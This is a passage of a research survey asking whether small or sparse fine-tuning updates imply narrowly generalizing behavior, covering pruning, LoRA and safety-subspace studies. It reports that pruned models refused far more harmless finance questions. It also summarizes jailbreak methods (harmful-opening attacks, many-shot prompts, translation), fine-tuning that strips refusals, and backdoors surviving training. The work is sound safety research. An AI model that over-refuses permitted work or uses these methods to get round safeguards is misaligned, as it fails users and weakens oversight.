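# Whether small, low-rank or sparse fine-tuning updates imply narrowly generalizing behavior

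## The inference from a small weight change to narrow behavior

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are billions of numbers, mostly arranged in matrices, that it uses to compute probabilities for the next token from the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the network predicts a huge body of raw text well. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows and turns the network into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn higher reward more likely. The update, written ΔW, is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it.

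Refusal is the standard example of a fine-tuned behavior. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, for instance, refuses when a user asks for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96.1% of this model's answers to 330 harmful instructions opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Developers can train on only a limited number of harmful prompts, so refusal is useful only if it also appears for prompts outside the training data. A behavior's reach is the range of inputs over which it appears, including inputs unlike the training data. Reach is narrow if the behavior appears only on inputs similar to the training examples, and broad if it also appears in other languages, formats and subjects.

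Researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning changes a model's weights very little, by one measure or another. It is tempting to conclude that the behavior must be thin as well. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Safety training changes little in the weights.
2. A small change to the weights holds little content.
3. Little content covers few situations.
4. So the trained behavior has narrow reach.

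This argument is a reconstruction, and no published work seems to state all of it. Different authors supply different steps, and some who supply the early steps would reject the conclusion. The first premise is an empirical claim with a good deal of evidence, at least on some measures of size. The middle steps are weak because "content" has no fixed meaning and "small" can change its meaning unnoticed between steps.

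### Where the argument comes from

The picture of fine-tuning as a mask over the pretrained model predates the papers. The RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, traces it to a drawing from December 2022, a month after the launch of ChatGPT. The drawing showed the pretrained GPT-3 as a monster, a "shoggoth", and the fine-tuned GPT-3 as the same monster holding up a tiny smiley-face mask. A version from February 2023 labeled the monster as pretraining, a small human face as SFT and the smiley as RL. A mask is small and hides only part of what is behind it, so the image suggests that fine-tuning is both thin and narrow, without an argument that one follows from the other.

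In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, fine-tuning into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

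Zhou and colleagues inferred superficiality from the small number of training examples, not from any measurement of the weights. They also reported that the model generalized well. On 20 test prompts unlike anything in the training set, they rated 45% of the answers excellent, 35% acceptable and 20% failures, close to the model's results on prompts in general. The training set contained only 13 safety examples, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and failed mostly when the intent was implicit. These samples are tiny, but the results count against citing the hypothesis as support for narrowness. The hypothesis contrasts format with knowledge, and a format such as "answer the question fully and politely" takes very little learning but applies to every question a user might ask.

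The hypothesis has not held up well in its original wording. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts that training after pretraining mostly draws out behavior latent in the model, but rejects the word "superficial". Its main example is that base models trained by RL on some mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part by changing only the last linear layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for each token. This reproduced the safety and non-toxicity of the fully aligned model, but left a clear gap on grade-school mathematics and on a test of truthfulness. Safety is therefore more superficial than mathematics on this measure,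 but the measure concerns where in the network a behavior can be produced, not how many kinds of input it covers.

The most careful restatement is by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They observe that people had argued for superficiality in different ways: few examples suffice, few parameters need to change, or a well-designed prompt does the job with no change at all. They put all of these on one scale, the length of a computer program. Let θ be the pretrained weights, T a task and δ a target score. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

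C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : the score of P on T, with access to θ, is at least δ }

where P ranges over programs. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many hard tasks have a short program of this kind once the program may use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the exact minimum, so the experiments give upper bounds, and some of these are strikingly low. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from below 30% to 72.2%. The restatement also answers part of the criticism. Critics had shown that performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning data, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues agree that very high scores may take much more information. Their claim is only that high scores are often cheap.

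This result is the best available support for the idea that fine-tuning adds little content, but it counts against inferring narrow behavior from that. The score in the definition is an average over a whole distribution of inputs, and a 545-byte program that answers most word problems correctly is too small to be a list of answers. It works more like a short instruction to a model that can already do the arithmetic, and such an instruction can apply to endlessly many problems. The result does not show that the programs generalize to other kinds of problem, because each was tested on the kind it was built for. It is still a counterexample to the general rule that little content covers few situations.

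In the safety literature, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) come closest to making the whole argument, in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They trained small models on artificial instructions that each combined a task with an object, modeled on the way "design a bomb" is unsafe while "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are fine. They also ran parallel checks on Llama models. They found that safety fine-tuning changes the weights of the feed-forward layers only minimally, and that the change acts mainly on unsafe inputs, pushing their internal activations toward the null space of the weights (the directions that a matrix maps to zero). A jailbreak, a prompt built to get around refusal, produces activations that resemble those of a safe prompt, so the learned change does not act on them and the model answers. Jain and colleagues remark that earlier work had described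 such minimal changes without connecting them to the lack of robustness.

This explanation includes both a small change and a limited reach, but it is unclear whether the smallness causes the limited reach. The jailbreak succeeds because the change responds selectively to one pattern of activations, which the jailbreak does not show. A far larger change with the same selectivity would presumably fail on the same prompts. One family of jailbreaks in the experiment also uses task words that never occurred in the safety data, although each has the same function as a word that did. This imitates a user who translates a harmful request into a language missing from the safety data. Narrow training data could cause that failure whatever the size of the update.

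Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL leaves most weights unchanged and suggested that this may be why RL preserves a model's earlier abilities better than SFT does. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that under certain conditions a local edit must change a model's outputs elsewhere, however little the parameters move. They present this as a refutation of the intuition that a large model should absorb a local edit without altering unrelated behavior, especially when its parameters barely move.

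### What "small" can mean

At least five different quantities go by the name of the size of an update.

- The number of trained parameters: how many numbers the training procedure was free to adjust.
- The number of changed entries: how many stored weights differ afterwards. An update that leaves most of them the same is sparse.
- The rank: the number of independent directions in which the update can change a matrix's output.
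- The norm: the total size of the change, usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all entries.
- The number of bits: the length of the shortest description that lets someone rebuild the update, or at least its effect, from the pretrained model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way of fine-tuning with few trained parameters, shows how these come apart. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

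W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only A and B, so the update ΔW = BA has rank at most r. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) swaps the letters A and B in this formula. LoRA adapters typically amount to less than 1% of a model's parameters.

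A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with seven or eight billion parameters, has 16,777,216 entries. With r = 1, B is a column and A is a row of 4,096 numbers each, so LoRA trains 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% of the total. But the entry of BA in row i and column j is the i-th number of B times the j-th number of A, so if none of the trained numbers is zero, all 16.8 million entries of the matrix change.

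Now leave LoRA aside and change only the diagonal of the matrix, the 4,096 entries where the row number equals the column number. More than 99.9% of the entries stay exactly as they were. Yet if no diagonal change is zero, this update has rank 4,096, the highest possible, because each diagonal entry alters the output in a direction of its own. The two updates can even have the same norm. It takes a change of 0.001 in every entry for the rank-one update, and of 0.064 in each diagonal entry for the other:

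| Measure | Rank-one update, every entry changed by 0.001 | Diagonal update, each diagonal entry changed by 0.064 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained numbers | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Changed entries | 16,777,216 | 4,096 |
| Rank | 1 | 4,096 |
| Norm | 4.096 | 4.096 |
| Storage at 16 bits per trained number | 16 kilobytes | 8 kilobytes |

Whether an update counts as small depends on whether one measures its rank or its sparsity, and real training produces updates that are small by one measure but not the other. LoRA updates are low-rank and usually dense. The RL updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined were sparse and almost full-rank.

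An update can change billions of weights and still contain little information, measured in bits. Each update in the table repeats a single number, so one line of code could generate either of them, and the storage figures overstate their information content. The same is true of full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Anyone with the pretrained model, the training data and the exact training script can rebuild the result, so the update contains no more information than the data and script do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the example of a model with 3 billion parameters and a mathematics dataset of about 30 million bits. Storing the update at even one bit per parameter would take a hundred times as much space as storing the data. By contrast, Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, and still obtained a large gain in mathematics.

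The argument from small to narrow works only if the update is small in bits, because its next step is about the update's content. Most of the evidence for its first premise concerns trained parameters, changed entries or rank. Capping the number of trained parameters limits the bits, at a fixed precision. Low rank or few changed entries limit them more loosely. The diagonal of one matrix, for example, can store 8 kilobytes of arbitrary information, many times the length of the program that raised the word-problem score to 72.2%. None of the five measures counts how many inputs the update affects. The norm comes closest to limiting behavior, because it caps how far the update can shift a layer's output for an input vector of a given length. But this limits only the strength of the effect at that layer, and the same modest shift could occur on every input the model receives.

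### Size, ease of undoing and reach

Much of the support for narrowness comes from work on a different question, how easily someone can remove a trained behavior. The word "shallow" is used for both, and for several other properties. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls the alignment that models receive after pretraining "fundamentally shallow" for four reasons: fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can undo it, it acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, it needs only a small fraction of the neurons, and a single direction in the model's internal activations can control it. The first reason concerns how easily the alignment is undone, the second where in the answer it acts, and the last two its size and location in the model. None of them directly measures how many kinds of harmful request the model refuses.

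Qi and colleagues, the source for the point about tokens, use "shallow" to mean that safety training changes the model's probabilities mainly at the start of its answer. When they forced a pretrained Llama-2 model with no safety training to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, when an attacker forces a safety-trained model to begin with the first words of a harmful answer, it often continues that answer. Safety training generalizes poorly to these cases, but Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which rarely show a refusal after a harmful opening. Adding such examples made the model more robust.

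Researchers who find that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights usually infer that it is also fragile. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, identified about 3% of the weights as critical only to safety and suggested that this sparsity may help explain why fine-tuning so easily compromises safety. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* likewise proposes that a few essential components can provide a model's guardrails, since safety training essentially teaches a binary choice between fulfilling a request and refusing it. That choice gives the model very little to learn, but the model can face it on every request. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes more cautiously that localized components suggest some refusal behavior is modular but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter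 added at the end.

How easily a behavior can be removed does not reliably show how broadly it applies. Before any attack, the Llama-2 chat model that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests from a benchmark covering 11 kinds of harm. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised that to 87.9%, so the model's refusals were very easy to remove even though they had covered a fairly wide range of plain requests. A backdoor is narrow by design, since it is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, yet *Beyond Safe Data* cites evidence that backdoors can survive SFT, RL and training against adversarial prompts.

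## What pruning shows about where safety behavior sits

The claim that only about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety alone rests on pruning, or setting chosen weights to zero. Engineers normally prune a network to make it smaller, so they zero the weights that matter least. Wei and colleagues instead zeroed the weights that seemed to matter most for safe answers, then checked whether safety disappeared while the model's other abilities survived. Neurologists reason similarly when they infer what a brain region does from what a patient can no longer do after it is injured.

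### How pruning assigns a behavior to weights

Nobody can zero eight billion weights one at a time and rerun the tests after each. A shortcut from calculus makes the search feasible. The most developed version comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, whose second author led the 2024 study. They start with pairs of a prompt and a response that show the behavior, and compute the loss

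L = −log p(response | prompt)

which is low when the model finds the response likely. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as a single weight w changes. If that rate stayed the same all the way down to zero, zeroing the weight would change the loss by

L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

If a weight is 0.02 and its gradient is −3, zeroing it should raise the loss by about 0.06. The response becomes less likely, so the weight was supporting the behavior. If the gradient were +3, zeroing the weight would lower the loss, so the weight was working against the behavior. One forward and backward pass gives the gradients of all the weights, and averaging the estimates over a few hundred examples gives a ranking of the weights.

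A high rank does not make a weight specific to the behavior. A model needs grammar to write malware instructions, and the weights behind its grammar will rank high for malware as well as for recipes. Orgad and colleagues therefore compute a second ranking on ordinary instructions and their answers, and strike from the first list every weight that stands near the top of the second:

pruned weights = top weights for the behavior − top weights for ordinary tasks

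The cutoffs for the two lists were chosen by trying many combinations and keeping one that removed most of the behavior with little loss of general ability. The number of pruned weights therefore depends partly on those cutoffs and on what counts as an ordinary task.

The estimate is also crude because it treats each weight separately, although the researchers zero thousands together. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, tries to avoid two other problems with removal experiments. First, setting a neuron's activation to zero can feed the network a signal unlike anything it normally receives, and the resulting change in behavior may have nothing to do with safety. The study instead substitutes the neuron's average value on safe requests. Second, backup neurons can take over from missing ones and hide their importance,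 so the study repeats the search after finding a first set of neurons.

### Removing the ability to produce harmful answers

Most pruning studies of safety make a safe model unsafe. Orgad and colleagues instead looked for the weights behind harmful compliance, the ability to write a harmful answer once a jailbreak has got past the model's refusals. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Zeroing roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights substantially reduced harmful compliance. In a model with eight billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

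Scores ran from 0 to 1, with high scores only for answers that both complied and contained specific, relevant information. The hardest test disabled the model's refusals and also supplied the first words of a harmful answer. On requests from a benchmark not used in the ranking, the Llama model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14 billion parameters) and 0.46 (32 billion), so some of the ability to answer harmful requests remained. Pruned models that could still refuse tended to go back to refusing even after a harmful opening, while those that could not often produced repetitive or incoherent text.

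Other attacks gave similar results, except for many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests. With 256 such exchanges, pruning cut the smaller Qwen model's score from 0.286 to 0.021, but it cut the Llama model's score only from 0.425 to 0.239. With 16 exchanges, the pruned Llama model did slightly worse than the original.

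Two controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. Zeroing random weights of similar magnitude, with the same number in each part of the network, changed almost nothing. Zeroing the weights that came next in the ranking reduced harmful answers less than zeroing the original set did, and in the Llama model it damaged instruction following more.

#### One set of weights for many kinds of harm

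To see whether different kinds of harm depend on different weights, Orgad and colleagues ranked the weights using examples of one kind, pruned the model, and tested it on another kind. They removed examples that belonged to both, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when testing malware against privacy violations. Pruning for one kind of harm substantially reduced nearly all the others. Weights identified from malware requests also mattered for hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The sets of weights identified from different harms overlapped considerably, but they had almost no overlap with the weights for answering trivia questions.

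The effect also held across languages. The researchers translated harmful requests into nine languages, including Arabic, Korean, Bengali and Swahili, and added an English role-playing instruction that makes jailbreaks more effective. Pruning reduced the scores of all three models by more than 99%. The pruned models could still refuse in this test, and they do so more readily than the originals, so extra refusals probably account for part of the drop. However, pruning these weights only occasionally protected against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

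Pruning does not separate every ability this cleanly. As a comparison, the researchers pruned the weights most important for answering 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, the capacity for harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. They conclude that separability is a property of harmful compliance and that the method would not find it for just any ability. The comparison is slightly biased, since a useful harmful answer needs facts and the scoring rewards specific information, but it does show that the method can fail to separate two abilities.

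#### Separability grows during training

Orgad and colleagues also pruned published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from successive stages of its training. One later stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

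| Last completed stage | Reduction when the attacker supplies a harmful opening | Reduction when refusal is also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | not tested |
| SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| RL | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After SFT, pruning seems to work mainly by strengthening refusal, because much of its effect disappears when the model cannot refuse. From DPO onward, it directly impairs the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B fits this pattern, since the same pruning budget produced a reduction of 47.5% in the pretrained model and 92.2% in the fine-tuned one. Pretrained Qwen models were already easy to separate, but they also refused many harmful requests before any pruning, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of refusal. Mistral-7B-Instruct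 learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and pruning achieved a reduction of only 12.2% when its refusals were disabled.

Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training concentrates harmful compliance into fewer, more separable weights, an effect they call mechanistic compression. They concede that later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, and that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause. If they are right, the small number of weights is a result of safety training. That fits poorly with the idea of fine-tuning as a mask, which would leave the organization of the underlying model unchanged.

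#### Producing harm and recognizing it

A model that can no longer write malware instructions might still be able to explain why they are dangerous. The researchers tested this by asking pruned models to judge whether requests were harmful and explain what was wrong with them. The models mostly refused at first, but supplying a neutral or expected opening showed that both abilities were largely intact. The pruned Llama model still labeled practically every harmful request as harmful, and the quality of its explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. However, it also labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

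The weights that the method found for producing harm, refusing, explaining and detecting hardly overlapped. In the Llama model, however, the researchers could not remove detection without also reducing trivia accuracy and text coherence. The model's recognition of harm, which its refusals presumably depend on, is therefore linked to its general use of language. Further fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored harmful answers in the pruned models, which indicates that most of the underlying knowledge had survived. Some of the restored answers had the format of a harmful answer but no usable content.

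Pruning also affected how models answered harmless questions on topics close to those they refuse, though general benchmarks barely showed this. The largest drop on those benchmarks was in instruction following, partly because the pruned models refused too much. The researchers then tried harmless questions about personal finance, where models also learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. The Llama model's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models rarely refused, but after pruning the smaller one apologized in 73% of its answers before helping.

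### Earlier counts and their stability

Wei and colleagues studied Llama-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They found that removing about 2.5% of the ranks, fewer than 100 of the 4,096 independent directions in a typical matrix, compromised safety while largely preserving general ability, as did removing 3% of the weights. Both figures exclude the parts that safety shares with ordinary tasks. Removing the top-ranked safety weights without that exclusion also eliminated safety, but average accuracy on six language tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing only the most important direction for safety lowered accuracy to 0.38. The parts of the network that matter most for safety are therefore also needed for ordinary tasks.

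The two studies' headline figures, 3% and 0.001%, differ by a factor of thousands. The studies concern different behaviors and models, but the pruning method also affects the figure. To prepare their tests, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in the same models with two kinds of pruning. One zeroed about 2,600 times as many weights as the other but had similar effects on behavior, apart from somewhat more damage to general ability. The number of weights removed is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has learned about refusing.

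The weights identified as important for safety also vary with the harmful requests used to find them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran several published methods on ten different sets of harmful requests and compared the resulting "safety regions". They measured overlap as the number of weights that all ten regions share divided by the number that appear in at least one. With the loss-based score that Wei and colleagues used, the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat had an overlap of 0.29, which fell to 0.18 after weights important for ordinary tasks were excluded. For a method that looks for whole neurons, the same exclusion reduced the overlap from 0.62 to 0.16 in the same model. The team could not reproduce the original result for a method based on groups of layers.

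These overlaps are low for a supposedly fixed part of the model, though far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share almost none. But much of the overlap comes from weights that also serve ordinary tasks, and what remains without them depends heavily on the examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the safety circuitry may be distributed and vary with the input, or that other neurons may compensate for missing ones.

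If safety depends on one fixed set of weights, freezing them should preserve it during further training. Tests of this have given mixed results. Wei and colleagues froze the weights that ranked highest for safety, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, which is known to weaken refusal. Freezing helped somewhat when there were only ten training examples. With 100 examples, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests when nothing was frozen and 89% when about two thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning opens new routes around the original mechanism. But Li and colleagues point out that two other groups reported that freezing the regions they had identified did preserve safety.

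### Whether safety has directions of its own

Pruning acts on individual weights. Safety might instead have its own set of directions, each a pattern of change across a whole weight matrix. Several proposed defenses assume this and try to protect safety by keeping later updates out of those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

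They began with the update between each pretrained base model and its aligned version, and sorted the update's directions from the largest change to the smallest. The largest ones span the candidate safety subspace. Next they fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and split each new update Δ into a part inside the subspace, PΔ, and a part outside it. The share of the update inside is

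share = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where ‖·‖ is the norm. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful training should use it more than mathematics training does. It did not. The share was the same for both, and the same as for randomly chosen directions.

When the researchers kept only the part of an update inside the subspace, it changed behavior more than an equally large part along random directions. Harmful updates made the model more harmful, and mathematics updates generally made it better at mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions in general. In Llama-2-7B, however, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness. A quarter of the directions accounted for about 36% of the rise in harmfulness, against 10% for random ones, while the figures for mathematics were roughly 40% and 30%. The directions may therefore still have some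 special connection with safety in that model, although they are nothing like a separate safety component.

Comparing whole updates gave a clearer answer. Harmful fine-tuning reverses what alignment did, so if both worked through a subspace reserved for safety, their updates should overlap more than any other pair. In every layer of all five models, some other pair overlapped more. In the main comparisons, the harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most. Removing the alignment directions from an update trained on a mixture of harmful answers and mathematics reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced the gains in mathematics.

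This need not contradict the finding that harmful compliance separates cleanly from general ability, because the studies measured different things. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with more than 200 matrices, 40,000 to 80,000 weights average a few hundred per matrix, out of millions. Those weights could determine one behavior while barely affecting each matrix's dominant directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also limit their claim to linear subspaces and accept that a direction in a particular model's activations can control refusal.

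Model size may explain some of the remaining difference. Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful compliance from general ability by pruning a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but only with a considerable loss of general ability. Separation was best at 14 and 32 billion. The models in which Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct subspace are all in the size range where pruning also has trouble separating the two. Nobody seems to have run the subspace tests on the larger models, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter.

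### From few weights to narrow behavior

The pruning method is designed to exclude weights that safety shares with other abilities, so finding that safety occupies 3% of the weights or less is weaker support than it looks for the inference from small to narrow. Suppose that refusing harmful requests uses 40% of a model's weights, and that ordinary tasks use nearly all of the same ones. Excluding the shared weights might leave 3%, which would correctly count the weights unique to refusal but greatly understate how many refusal uses. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to interpret the request, identify the intent and write a sensible reply, and it does most of this with weights that it also uses to summarize a contract. Accuracy collapsed when Wei and colleagues pruned without excluding the shared weights, which shows how large the overlap is.

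A small addition could also affect behavior in many cases by using mechanisms the model already has, as the 545-byte program for word problems used arithmetic the model could already do. A few weights that connect an existing representation of harmful intent to a refusal might be enough for many languages and formats. Pruning cannot show whether a given model works this way, but it removes the reason to think that a small part unique to safety behavior must cover few cases.

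A second problem is that pruning tests whether weights are necessary for a behavior, not whether they are sufficient to produce it. Orgad and colleagues claim only necessity, and note that a model left with only the weights they pruned could not function at all. We can infer little about how broad a behavior is from how few weights it depends on. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms an extreme case in two OLMo models, where zeroing a few particular weights severely damages general performance. Not every model family has such weights, at least not among its largest weights. Where they do exist, their small number does not imply that the model's command of language is narrow.

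To test sufficiency, researchers must instead add something to a model that lacks the behavior. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They compared the neuron activations of a safety-trained model with those of a version without the safety training (a neuron here is an individual value computed in the middle of a feed-forward layer). They then copied the activations of the 20,000 neurons that differed most, 3% to 6% of the total depending on the model, into the version without safety training. This recovered over 90% of the safety improvement, while copying the same number of random neurons had no effect.

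Chen and colleagues selected the neurons using one dataset, but the copied activations also made answers safer on four other collections of harmful prompts, including one of jailbreaks written by users. So a small part of the network carried a behavior that generalized well beyond the data used to find it. These neurons were still not sufficient on their own, because the other neurons in the safety-trained model helped compute the copied values, and the receiving model supplied everything else needed to write an answer. The researchers also found that many of the neurons most important for safety were among the most important for helpfulness.

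The harmful-compliance experiments are the most direct counterexample to the rule that changing few weights changes behavior in few situations. Removing a tiny set of weights affects compliance with requests for malware, hate speech and instructions for physical harm, in several languages and under most of the attacks tried. This does not show that refusal itself has broad reach, because the ability to write harmful text comes mainly from pretraining.

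All of these results also describe the finished weights, whereas the argument's first premise is about the update. Zeroing a weight removes both its pretrained value and whatever fine-tuning added. A weight can therefore be critical to safety even if fine-tuning never changed it, and fine-tuning can change millions of weights that no pruning study would identify as critical. The 3% figure is thus compatible with a safety update of almost any size.

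## How few trained parameters post-training needs

Capping the number of trained parameters limits the update itself, unlike pruning. Researchers set the cap before fine-tuning, then measure how much of the usual improvement remains. They have lowered the cap from billions of parameters to 13, and in a few runs to one.

### When a low-rank adapter is enough

The most systematic comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025. The researchers tried LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every setting. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate puts one of them at a disadvantage.

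For SFT, Thinking Machines Lab used one dataset of general instructions and one of reasoning examples. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank. They kept improving, but each further step helped less. The lab interprets this as an adapter running out of capacity because the data contain more information than its parameters can hold. Most post-training datasets are small enough to avoid the problem.

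LoRA adapters also fell short for reasons unrelated to capacity. Those attached only to the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, did worse than those attached to the feed-forward matrices, despite having slightly more parameters (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion). Using a large batch of examples in each training step hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. The likely reason is that a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix.

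In RL on two sets of math problems, even a rank-1 adapter for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of training. Such an adapter has about 3 million parameters, less than 0.04% of the model's total. On a larger and harder set, adapters of different ranks for Qwen3-8B learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning and did about as well on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With both methods, the models learned to write longer solutions in which they backtracked and checked their work.

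Some researchers doubt that the lowest ranks are always enough. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compares ranks 1, 8, 16 and 32 and recommends a moderate rank for complex reasoning. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers.) *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) says only that LoRA matches full fine-tuning "in certain cases", and adds that LoRA's behavior is less well understood in RL than in SFT.

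### How much information a reward carries

Thinking Machines Lab had expected rank 1's success in RL because RL gives the model far less information per answer than SFT does. In SFT, the model learns from every token of an example answer. A typical language model's loss is about one bit per token, so a 1,000-token answer contains roughly 1,000 bits that the model could not have predicted. In RL on math problems, the model writes an answer of that length itself and then receives a single pass or fail, which provides at most one bit.

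The argument can be made more exact. In the policy gradient methods that most reasoning models use, the update from one answer is

G = A · ∇ log p(answer)

where A, the advantage, is how much better the answer's reward was than the average for that problem. The gradient ∇ log p(answer) depends only on the model and on the answer it happened to write. Neither gives any new information about which answers are correct, so all such information must come through A:

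I(G ; reward function | training so far) ≤ H(A)

The left side is the information the update contains about the reward function, and H(A) is the entropy of the advantage A. If A can take B different values, H(A) is at most log₂ B bits, regardless of the model's size.

In one math experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information at one bit per answer. The rank-1 adapter had nearly ten times that many parameters, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on about 5.3 million answers, or at most 5.3 million bits by the same count. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that model's results.

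These figures are upper limits. A pass-or-fail reward gives a full bit only when the model has an even chance of success. At a 90% success rate it gives about 0.47 bits, and on a problem the model always fails it gives none. The RL limit applies only to this family of methods, since an RL method that trained a model to predict its surroundings could extract far more from each attempt. The SFT figure is also an overestimate, because it counts the bits needed to memorize the data, including accidents of wording that do not help with new problems.

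The count supports the claim that RL adds little content, but a little content can still affect behavior broadly, as with the 545-byte program for word problems. The count also doesn't limit how many weights change, because each gradient can alter all of them.

### Training 13 parameters

Ordinary LoRA cannot go far below 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, since even at rank 1 it needs a number for every row and every column of each matrix. Morris and colleagues got around this with a method they call TinyLoRA, which works in four steps:

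1. Split each frozen matrix W into its independent directions, order them by how strongly W acts along them, and keep only the top r. This gives three fixed matrices, U, Σ and V. The main experiments used r = 2.
2. Place a small r by r matrix R between them, so that W' = W + UΣRVᵀ. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, stops here and trains R. That takes at least one number per matrix, or 560 for a Llama model with 80 layers of seven matrices each.
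3. Replace R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ, and train only the weights v₁ to vᵤ.
4. Let many matrices share the same v. If they all do, and u = 1, the entire update depends on one trained number.

Each trained number scales a preset pattern of changes that covers whole matrices. Training 13 numbers can therefore alter nearly every entry of every adapted matrix, while the update to each matrix has a rank of at most 2.

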